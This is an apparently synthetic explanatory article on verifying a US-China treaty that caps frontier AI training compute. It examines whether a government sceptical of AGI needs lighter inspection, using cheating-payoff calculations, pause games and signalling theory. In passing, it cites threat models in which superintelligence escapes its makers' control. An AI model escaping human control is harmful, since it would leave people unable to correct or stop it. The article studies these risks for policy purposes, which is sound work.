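# Cheating and verification in an AI agreement when one side doubts AGI

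## The agreement, the two parties and the basic calculation behind cheating

An agreement to limit frontier AI would be a form of arms control. Rival states would promise to restrict how they develop the most capable AI systems, and each would check that the others complied. The main worry behind such proposals is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, and the more powerful systems that might follow. The United States and China are the natural first parties because most frontier development takes place there.

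Any arms control agreement may tempt its parties to cheat, and the temptation depends on what they think they would gain. One government may expect AGI within a few years and believe that whoever has it first will dominate the other, while its rival may think AGI is distant, improbable or overrated. Some people infer that the doubting government has little reason to cheat and needs little checking. Others reply that checking matters more, because outsiders cannot be sure what a government believes now, let alone what it will believe in three years.

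### What a frontier limit could say

A frontier limit is an agreed cap on developing the most capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out such a limit in a draft treaty. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft caps the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in a training run, the computation that produces a model. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP require approval and monitoring, and smaller runs require neither.

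The cap would forbid new training runs on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows at what scale training produces a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

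Computing power is suited to control by treaty because it depends on physical objects. AI chips are expensive and specialised, few firms make them, and a frontier model needs thousands. Under the draft, the parties would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and monitor how data centres use them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be at a monitored site.

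A rough calculation gives the number of chips a cheat would have to hide. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision. Sixteen of them, running at half that rate, would reach the level at which monitoring begins in about two weeks and the 10^24 ceiling in about four years. To reach the ceiling in a month, a secret project would need nearly 800 chips. A run a hundred times larger would need nearly 80,000 in the same time.

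A fixed cap on training computation allows more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that pace, a training run at the cap would after four years produce a model as capable as one that previously took about 80 times as much computation. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold on its own. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. Compliance with that restriction is harder to check than the number of chips, and the plan relies on intelligence work, interviews and whistleblowers among the thousands or tens of thousands of people who have the skills.

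Cheating here means secretly breaking the limit while remaining a party to the agreement. Open withdrawal is a different problem, and the draft has separate remedies for open violations, from diplomacy and sanctions up to action to disrupt the offending project. Each party uses verification to check that the other is complying, mainly to detect secret violations.

Verification must above all prevent breakout, a secret advance that succeeds before the other side can answer it. The response window is the time available to detect such an advance and answer it before it becomes decisive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may leave this window short, because AI chips would still exist and a state that decided to break the rules could quickly put them to use. If the parties dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher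 and colleagues accept the shorter window so that people can keep the benefits of present AI, and they rely on strong verification and a readiness to enforce the rules to compensate for it.

### The sceptical state and the convinced state

In their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues assume that leaders already share a fear of artificial superintelligence (ASI). They define ASI as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. To prevent it, they would halt progress before AGI, because an AGI able to automate AI research might lead to superintelligence within months or a few years. They expect a "very ASI-concerned" coalition led by Washington and Beijing to succeed, but observed that, as of mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

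The two governments may not become concerned about AGI at the same time. The convinced state expects AGI and thinks it would be decisive, while the sceptical state thinks AGI is unlikely or would have little value. Only these beliefs define the roles, so either the United States or China could fill either one, and they could later switch roles. "What a state believes" is shorthand for the judgement of the leaders who could order or forbid a secret programme.

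People who talk about "taking AGI seriously" often merge three separate beliefs. The first is about whether and when AGI will arrive. Some independent forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for the automation of AI research. A government might accept these dates or dismiss them as salesmanship.

A government may be sure that AGI will arrive and still expect little from being first, perhaps because it thinks rivals would copy the system within months, or that limited factories and energy supplies would restrict what the system could achieve. Scher and colleagues, however, think that a superintelligence that did what its owner wanted might bring unrivalled economic, military or technological power. A state's valuation of AGI is what it expects to gain by having AGI first, allowing for its doubt that AGI will come. The valuation can therefore be low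 either because the state doubts that AGI will come or because it expects little benefit from being first.

The calculation also includes the danger of AI. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10 to 25%. Anthropic still builds frontier models, which shows that people can easily rate both the danger and the value of AI highly.

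Believing that AGI is dangerous reduces the incentive to cheat, unlike believing that it is near or powerful. A government that thinks AGI is near, powerful and likely to escape its makers' control has a strong reason to want the limit and a weaker reason to break it, because its own secret project might end in disaster. A government that thinks AGI is near, powerful and safe has a strong reason to cheat. Both count as convinced states. The sceptical state may worry a good deal about AI without expecting AGI. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and geopolitical instability, so people who don't fear a machine takeover might still support it. A sceptical state might sign for those reasons, or because the convinced state offers it something in return for giving up a technology it does not much want.

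### Where US-China diplomacy stands

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI risk but have not agreed on any limit on frontier AI. On 24 September 2026, China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, during that month's round of talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). President Xi Jinping was in Washington on a state visit that week, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) summed up his White House meeting with President Donald Trump as Xi urging safeguards while Trump resisted curbs.

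The visit produced two commitments. Citing the White House fact sheet, Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and would open a channel for communicating about incidents. It remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two commitments, with the next round in November. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), found no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted a Beijing analyst who saw the working-level arrangements as an effort to make stability more durable.

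"Super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, and Xinhua's bulletin calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The name therefore does not show that either government has accepted the forecast of smarter-than-human systems on which Scher and colleagues base their treaty.

Before the November round, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington wanted the two sides to share methods of testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

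Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Xinhua's longer account in Chinese, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump listed super intelligence, along with farm goods and energy, as a field for more cooperation. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told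 NBC both sides favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was. On the same day, Trump rejected strong regulation of the technology.

None of these accounts mentions a cap on training, a duty to declare chips or a right to inspect. They also don't describe a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised November round took place as its own session or was replaced by the leaders' meeting. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in data centres abroad. The United States thus limits Chinese computing power unilaterally, with no matching limit on its own. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

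Scher and colleagues propose working towards their treaty in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and transparency. An exchange of testing methods and an alert line would fit that first stage. The public statements do not show which government doubts AGI, if either does. Xi was addressing AI's dangers when he called for human control, and Trump has said he wants to beat China in AI, but neither statement is a forecast of AGI.

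### When cheating pays

Suppose that a frontier limit is in force and one party considers a secret programme to build AGI. Four quantities enter its decision, along with the chance of detection:

- *b* is its credence, the probability it gives to the programme's yielding AGI if nobody interferes.
- *V* is the value it places on having AGI first.
- *k* is the cost of the programme, including the cost of hiding it.
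- *F* is the penalty if the other side catches it, such as sanctions, the collapse of the agreement or an open race against an alarmed rival.

Let *q* be the chance that the other side detects the programme within the response window. Discovery after a successful breakout comes too late to count. The state pays *k* in every case. With probability 1 − *q* the programme stays hidden and brings an expected prize of *bV*. With probability *q* the other side finds and stops it, and the state gets the penalty in place of the prize. Cheating pays when

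(1 − *q*)*bV* − *k* − *qF* > 0.

Moving the terms that contain *q* to one side gives *bV* − *k* > *q*(*bV* + *F*). The left side is the profit from a programme that faces no risk of detection. The right side is the expected loss from detection, which takes away the prize and adds the penalty. The two sides balance at

*q** = (*bV* − *k*) / (*bV* + *F*).

This is the deterrence threshold, the lowest chance of detection at which cheating is no longer worthwhile. If *bV* is smaller than *k*, the formula gives a negative number and the threshold is zero, because the programme would leave the cheater worse off even with no chance of detection.

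Suppose *V* = 100, *k* = 1 and *F* = 10, so that the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of the programme and the penalty is ten times that cost. These numbers are illustrative, chosen for this reference and not based on any published estimate.

| Credence in AGI (*b*) | Expected prize (*bV*) | Deterrence threshold (*q**) | Rise in threshold for one more point of credence, at that level |
|---|---|---|---|
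| 1% | 1 | 0% | about 9 points |
| 5% | 5 | about 27% | about 5 points |
| 50% | 50 | about 82% | about 0.3 points |

A state that gives AGI a 1% chance would just break even by cheating with no risk of being caught, so any chance of detection deters it. If it gives AGI a 5% chance, the other side needs a better than 25% chance of catching it to deter it. At 50%, the other side needs a better than 80% chance, and this rises only to 90% even if the state is certain that AGI would follow.

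The threshold rises fastest at low credences. Moving from 1% to 5% adds 27 percentage points to the required chance of detection, while moving from 50% to 54% adds about one. When the expected prize is small relative to the penalty, increasing the prize raises the threshold substantially. Once the expected prize is much larger than the penalty, the state is already willing to cheat unless detection is nearly certain, so a further increase changes little.

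*b* and *V* affect the result only through their product, *bV*. A state that doubts AGI is coming, and gives a 5% chance to a prize of 100, has the same threshold as one that doubts AGI is worth much, and gives a 50% chance to a prize of 10. The danger of AGI lowers *V*. Suppose a government sees a one-in-ten chance that AGI, once built, would be catastrophic for its builder, and counts that as a loss of 500. The net value of the prize falls from 100 to 40, and at a credence of 50% the threshold falls from 82% to 63%. Fear of AGI can therefore reduce the need for checking even in a state that does not doubt AGI's arrival or power.

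Raising the penalty from 10 to 50 lowers the chance of detection needed to deter a state from 27% to about 7% at a credence of 5%, and from 82% to 49% at a credence of 50%. Raising the cost of the programme from 1 to 5 removes the low-credence state's incentive to cheat altogether, but lowers the high-credence state's threshold only to 75%. Measures that make secrecy expensive therefore deter a sceptical state much more readily than a convinced one. Falling costs can also create an incentive to cheat. If computing were the whole cost and became two thirds cheaper in a year, in line with the trend that Scher and colleagues cite, a state still at 1% credence would go from needing no deterrent to needing a 6% chance of detection.

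The formula describes a single decision by a state that weighs gains and losses in proportion to their probabilities. Deterrence depends on the would-be cheat's own estimate of *q*, which may differ from the inspectors' real chance of success. The formula also assumes that AGI is the only gain from cheating and that *b* is known and fixed. On these assumptions, a modest chance of detection, or none, seems enough to keep the sceptical state from cheating. This raises the question of whether a low *b* justifies less verification.

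## The case that a state which values AGI little needs less checking

A state that expects little from AGI has little to gain from a secret programme to build it, so even a modest chance of detection may deter it. In that case, the other side can use fewer inspectors and monitor fewer sites, or perhaps rely on its own intelligence services alone. Lighter checks cost less and expose fewer secrets, so both governments should find the agreement easier to accept.

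People who design verification tend to assume the opposite. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which asks how the United States and China could check each other's compliance, assumes that the benefits of a violation "may appear very large" and plans for states that spend billions of dollars on evading the checks. On the low-temptation view, such planning is sensible for a convinced state but needlessly expensive for a sceptical one.

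### How a smaller temptation makes agreement easier

A formal model in Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) supports this reasoning. One state can arm secretly, while the other monitors it and offers concessions as long as it finds no violation. The first state weighs the expected gain from arming, minus the cost, against the concessions it would lose if caught. A deal requires enough monitoring to make the expected loss at least as large as the expected gain, so a smaller gain means that less monitoring is needed.

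Sometimes spies and satellites already provide enough monitoring, and the two states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, which involves no inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed on limits for large warships, which they could count through espionage, but failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspectors. The monitoring needed also depends on how much a state would gain by cheating. Coe and Vaynman note that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because cheating on the cap would change the balance of power less.

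Avoiding inspections is valuable because inspectors learn things unrelated to compliance. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that inspectors checking a training run might discover how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres serve its security agencies. In 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Washington wanted seven. The two governments had other disagreements too, but the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections. A government that needs less assurance can accept fewer inspections. Reducing the cost of monitoring could also help an agreement last. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates that halving this cost would extend an illustrative pause on frontier AI from about 19 months to about 32.

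Light checks may also be the only ones a sceptical state will accept. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that states would tolerate a fairly high risk of revealing secrets because they would benefit so much from a treaty on superintelligence. A government that doubts superintelligence would see a smaller benefit and have less reason to open its data centres. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that the more strongly governments believe in large-scale AI risk, the less they care about both sovereignty and verifiability. A doubting government might therefore resist inspectors at home but still demand firm proof that its rival is complying.

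### China as the sceptical state

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, make the best-known case that China, one of the two main parties, is sceptical of AGI. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (The Wire China, 2025), they wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent and saw present methods as a promising step that would probably fall short. They also wrote that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and that it was unclear whether they wanted it. The leaders were promoting the use of AI across the economy, partly to reduce the country's dependence on low-cost exports, and showed no sign of funding a Manhattan Project for AGI.

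Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that there is "far more scope for cooperation" than people often assume. They cite China's growing interest in AI safety, including a cooperation framework that leading Chinese AI institutions issued in February 2025. But they do not argue for light verification or discuss inspections or cheating. Their conclusion supports lighter checks only if a state that is not racing now would still have no reason to race once its rival had stopped. A government may stay out of a race because it thinks the prize is worthless or because it expects to lose. In the second case, an agreement that halts the leader might draw the government in, because the prize would be easier to win.

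Other observers support parts of their account. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* also finds less discussion of AGI in China than in the United States, but names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents a debate on the issue between a believer, who takes the meeting between DeepSeek's founder and Xi Jinping as a sign of serious state backing, and a sceptic, who thinks Beijing was mainly encouraging private business. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke thought that the Trump administration had so far been more sceptical about AGI than its predecessor, so the United States might also be the side that doubts AGI.

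### When doubt makes a pause attractive

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to work out when two rival states would each choose to pause the development of superintelligence. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so any system it builds is safe, but it still suffers if a racing rival wins and loses control. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance that its system escapes control. A safe win is worth 1. Four variables determine what each state does:

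- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the laggard.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, falls on both states and can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how reliably the state with greater capability wins.

Different values lead to four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. In Safe Harmony, both states pause because catastrophe would do so much harm. In Preemption, both race, most often when they are nearly level. In Trust, each would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

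For an agreement, the important choice is what a state does when its rival is pausing. It pauses too if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/*σ*)) × *r* − 1,

where *r* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The table applies this formula to the three combinations of *W* and *σ* that Roussel and colleagues plot, and adds a state that sees little advantage in winning. Each result is the lowest value of *C* at which the state pauses.

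| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Two equal rivals | Laggard, with a gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 1.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.37 |

Reducing the winner's advantage or increasing the uncertainty makes pausing rational at a lower *C*. With *W* at 0.3, a state that is level with its rival would pause even if *C* were zero, because racing would still endanger its own chance of a safe win. This result supports the low-temptation argument for a state that believes in AGI but expects little benefit from being first.

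The result for uncertainty supports this case less than it seems to. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it. A higher *σ* mainly makes the winner harder to predict. A state that gives superintelligence only a 5% chance would have to multiply every payoff, including the catastrophe, by 0.05, and its choice between racing and pausing would stay the same. Doubt about AGI's arrival deters cheating only when a secret programme has costs or penalties that the state bears even if AGI never comes, such as *k* and *F* in the basic cheating calculation. If hiding a programme cost little and the penalty for discovery were light, even a small expected prize could tempt a state to cheat.

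A pause in this model is also temporary, so both states keep their chance of winning safely later. They therefore lose less by pausing than they would under a frontier limit with no end date.

In the model, subversion is the main reason to be wary of relaxing the checks. In the first row of the table, where the gap is 0.2, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both states pause and a 38% chance if it races while the leader pauses. For any *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard takes advantage of this by racing.

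A sceptical laggard would stay out of Subversion if it thought winning was worth little, but it might also doubt the danger, and that doubt makes racing more attractive. If it sets *C* at 2, it races only when it puts *W* above about 0.66, but if it dismisses the danger and sets *C* at zero, that threshold falls to about 0.22. A government that calls AGI "hype" may have a low estimate of both the prize and the danger, and in the model its estimate of the prize must then be very low to keep it from racing.

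Roussel and colleagues assume that both states face the same *C*, and leave differences in belief for future work. They also leave verification out of the model, though they acknowledge that a moratorium could be impractical without it. Their result therefore shows when a state would want to pause, but not how much checking its rival would need.

### Fear and indifference as restraints

A related argument appeared in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. One commenter proposed going further than the scenario's main plan and destroying many of the existing AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make new ones. Another commenter warned that a hidden project with 100,000 chips might then gain a large strategic advantage. The first commenter answered that probably neither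 government would want a covert project, because both would be "genuinely afraid of AI", and that espionage would have an over 70% chance of uncovering one, which the commenter expected to lead to bombing.

Another participant objected that fear would not remove the incentive to cheat, because each country could still gain power by building a system somewhat stronger than the agreement allowed. If both governments thought AI was very dangerous, they would set a lower cap and then be tempted to break it. The first commenter replied that countries sometimes keep their commitments out of honour. The objector accepted this but said that honour was separate from fear, which determines where the parties set the cap. Whether they respect it depends on honour, collusion and transparency, the objector argued.

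The objection holds when the cap includes a wide margin of safety, since a small violation might then bring an advantage at little risk, but it is too strong as a general rule. In the earlier calculation, a government valued AGI at 100 and a catastrophe at minus 500. If it put the chance of catastrophe above one in six, a secret AGI would be worth less than nothing to it, and it would not cheat even if it were certain to escape detection. However, the government would have to be very confident of the danger. A participant in the same discussion imagined that both governments knew how to build superintelligence cheaply and could run it unseen. Each would then need to be much more worried about losing control to refuse than to sign the deal.

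Both commenters were discussing governments that believe in powerful AI and fear it, so their exchange does not directly support relaxing checks on a sceptical state, which holds back because it sees nothing worth having. Fear can restrain a convinced state even when the expected gain is large, but indifference restrains a sceptical one only while the expected gain stays small. Indifference also gives the state no reason to be careful if an easy opportunity arises.

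### What compliance by a sceptical state would prove

If the low-temptation argument is right, a sceptical state will comply under light checks, and after a few years its clean record may seem to show that light checks were enough. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, give a reason for caution about that inference. Other scholars had noticed that states usually keep their treaties with little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose ones that require only modest changes.

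Downs and colleagues compare this with a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes. The orchestra has switched to easier pieces, but a board member might conclude that rehearsals are useless. They measure a treaty's difficulty by its "depth of cooperation", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

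The history of arms control gives some support to the argument Downs and colleagues make. The 1972 interim agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze American and Soviet land-based missile launchers at roughly existing levels, and SALT II, signed in 1979, allowed the two arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20% larger than announced. The treaties made around the end of the Cold War fit the argument less well. For example, the strategic arms reduction treaty (START) cut warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet system whose behaviour would have provided the comparison was disappearing anyway.

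A frontier limit would be shallow for a government that did not intend to build frontier AI. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with a shallow treaty and agree that it needs little enforcement, which supports the low-temptation argument. Coe and Vaynman go further and exclude from their analysis any state that would not arm even without a deal, because its rival would not need one. But a government's doubts about AGI do not determine how deep a particular limit is. The cap that Scher and colleagues drafted would rule out another training run like DeepSeek-R1's, which would be a real sacrifice for China's AI companies whatever Beijing thought of AGI.

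If the limit really does require a state to give up little that it wants, a clean record reveals almost nothing about whether the state would cheat if tempted. Suppose inspectors see a 50% chance that a government would cheat whenever it saw a benefit in doing so. If the government is so sceptical of AGI that it never sees a benefit, it will comply whether or not it is trustworthy, and the inspectors' estimate should stay at 50%. If it wants AGI enough to be tempted, and inspectors would catch 80% of secret programmes, a clean record should reduce their estimate to 17%. If they would catch only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%. Light checks on a sceptical state therefore produce weak evidence, both because the state faced little temptation and because the inspectors might have missed a violation.

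The compliance is still worth having, because the limit is meant to prevent dangerous development, and a state that builds nothing fulfils that purpose whatever its motives. But using its record of compliance to justify light checks later is risky. Downs and colleagues found that governments strengthened trade enforcement as they negotiated stricter rules. A frontier limit can become more demanding without any negotiation, because the same cap makes a state give up more once it begins to want AGI. Unless the parties had agreed in advance how to strengthen the checks, they would then be relying on checks designed for a state that was not tempted to cheat.

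## The case that doubt about a state's beliefs calls for more checking

The low-temptation argument depends on the other side knowing what the sceptical state believes. In practice, the other side has only that state's word and some indirect evidence. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* sets this difficulty aside by assuming that the parties hold similar beliefs about the economic benefits of AI. Without that assumption, each government has to guess how much the other wants AGI, and a promise of lighter inspection gives each a reason to mislead the other.

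### Why a statement of doubt proves little

The argument from private information comes from research on the causes of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight, when a settlement that matched the likely outcome would spare both sides the losses of war. Part of his answer is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that its rival does not, and has an incentive to misrepresent them.

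In Fearon's simplest model, state A can take part of what the two states dispute, and state B can either accept the loss or go to war. A does not know how much war would harm B, so it cannot tell how much it can take without provoking a war. Fearon then lets B make an announcement, without penalty, before A moves. If some announcement led A to take less, B would make it whether or not it was willing to fight, so A would learn nothing from it. Unless A chooses how much to take at random, it takes the same amount whatever B says.

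Even honest statements lose their value in this way. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Berlin gave it little weight. Three days earlier, Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". In the same crisis, German Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg hid how firmly Germany supported Austria so that his country would not look like the aggressor.

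A government with a secret AGI project would have a similar reason to understate its interest. Fearon was writing about war, but his reasoning also applies to inspections. Suppose a state gets fewer inspections if it declares that it doubts AGI. A sincere sceptic will declare its doubt to save trouble and protect its secrets, and a government that secretly expects AGI will do the same to give its project a better chance. Since both would make the declaration, if the other side thought there was a 20% chance that the state secretly expected AGI, it should still think so afterwards.

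Fearon allows that statements can convey information in some kinds of bargaining even when they carry no penalty, and that governments that deal with each other repeatedly can build a reputation for honesty. Reputation offers less protection under a frontier limit, because a single successful breakout might be decisive. Declaring doubt may also hurt a state, since calling AGI worthless weakens its claim to compensation for giving it up. That would deter only a government that cared more about the compensation than about its secret project.

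Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments sometimes cannot commit to keeping a bargain, even when they understand each other's motives perfectly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to the period before one state develops superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. Under a frontier limit, even a government that sincerely doubts AGI cannot guarantee that it will keep doubting it.

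### A sincere sceptic and a hidden believer

A hidden believer is a state that says it doubts AGI but privately gives it a good chance. Suppose a sincere sceptic gives AGI a 5% chance and a hidden believer gives it 50%. As in the earlier calculation, the prize is worth 100, a secret programme costs 1 and the penalty for being caught is 10. The other side can choose a light inspection regime, which detects 30% of violations in time, or a strict one, which detects 85% and costs 5 more. It would lose 100 from an undetected breakout. These numbers are illustrative.

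| | Light regime (30% detection) | Strict regime (85% detection) |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere sceptic's expected gain from cheating | −0.5 | −8.75 |
| Hidden believer's expected gain from cheating | +31 | −2 |
| Other side's expected cost if it faces a sincere sceptic | 0 | 5 |
| Other side's expected cost if it faces a hidden believer | 70 | 5 |

Both regimes deter the sincere sceptic, but only the strict one deters the hidden believer. Under the light regime, a hidden believer cheats and has a 70% chance of escaping detection, so the other side's expected loss is 70. The strict regime avoids that loss but adds a burden of 5, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of facing a hidden believer exceeds 5/70, or about 7%.

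This figure assumes that an undetected programme always succeeds. If the other side thought, as the hidden believer does, that it would succeed only half the time, the expected loss would be 35, and the strict regime would be worthwhile if the chance of facing a hidden believer exceeded about 14%. A state with a credence above 63% would cheat even under the strict regime. The regime would still catch 85% of such attempts, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of facing that kind of state exceeded about 9%.

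The light regime also requires a much more accurate estimate of the rival's credence. It deters a state with a credence of 5% but not one at 6%, and no intelligence service could measure a government's belief that precisely. The strict regime deters any state with a credence below 63%, so a large error in that estimate would often make no difference.

Checks designed for the rival's average belief can be too weak to deter a hidden believer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the rival is the sincere sceptic and a 10% chance that it is the hidden believer. Its average credence is 9.5%, and a detection rate of 44% would deter a state that actually held that belief. But 44% is more than the sincere sceptic requires and far too little for the hidden believer, which would still expect to gain about 23 by cheating. The other side has to decide whether the regime should deter the hidden believer,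 because a compromise between the two cases would add inspections without removing the main danger.

The example also limits the claim that uncertainty calls for more checking. A state whose beliefs are unknown needs more checking than a known sceptic, but no more than a state that openly expects AGI and has the same credence as the hidden believer.

### What would make indifference credible

A declaration of doubt would be more convincing if it came with an action that a sincere sceptic would take but a hidden believer would find too costly. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can back their words with costs. They can sink costs by spending money upfront, for example to mobilise troops, or tie their hands by exposing themselves to punishment if they later break their word. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two more. Instalment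 costs fall due later whatever the state does, while reducible costs are paid at the start and partly or wholly recovered if the state acts as it promised. In Quek's experiments, each kind could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use these four kinds of signal in a game about whether the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage from AI to threaten their survival. The game does not address whether a state believes in AGI, but it is still useful here because a state that professes indifference to AGI also has to prove motives that outsiders cannot see.

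In the game, state A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal that lowers its own payoff by *m*. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would lower each side's payoff by *c*. If B holds back, A gains the advantage and decides whether to exploit it. Exploitation is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one, and it lowers B's payoff by *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is larger than *c*.

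Sunk costs do not help B tell whether A is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive A gains more from avoiding war than a restrained A does, because peace gives it the chance to dominate B later. It will therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained A would accept. Instalment costs do not help B either, for the same reason.

Tied hands and reducible costs can work because A bears the cost only if it breaks its promise. If *m* is at least as large as *V*<sub>D</sub>, even an aggressive A does better by keeping its promise. Both types then send the signal, so B still does not know which type it faces, but it does not need to know because either type will keep the promise. The signal separates the types only if an aggressive A would rather fight at once than hold the advantage without using it, perhaps because it fears that B will catch up.

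The same problem arises when a state offers to pay for lighter inspection. In the earlier example, the light regime is worth 31 to the hidden believer, which would comply under the strict one. Suppose it is worth 3 to the sincere sceptic, which wants only to avoid inconvenience and protect its secrets. A fee of 10 would deter the sceptic but not the hidden believer. Expensive gestures, such as funding a large international safety institute, are therefore weak evidence about a government's interest in AGI if nothing but the expense recommends them.

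A deposit that the state forfeits if inspectors catch it cheating is more promising, but deterring the hidden believer under the light regime would take a deposit of about 103, slightly more than the prize. The deposit must be this large because a secret programme has a 70% chance of escaping detection under the light regime, whereas a state that exploits its advantage in Patell and Guest's game always incurs the penalty. If inspectors could detect 60% of violations, a deposit of about 22 would be enough. Deposits can therefore replace some inspection but are a poor substitute for most of it.

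Patell and Guest see other difficulties with deposits. A sum large enough to deter an aggressive state might be politically impossible, and a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. Such a country might also take the deposit back by force. Public promises have a similar weakness. Nobody can punish a violation that remains secret, and even if it is discovered, voters may not punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if their own country benefits. Other states may also have little power over a government with a decisive advantage.

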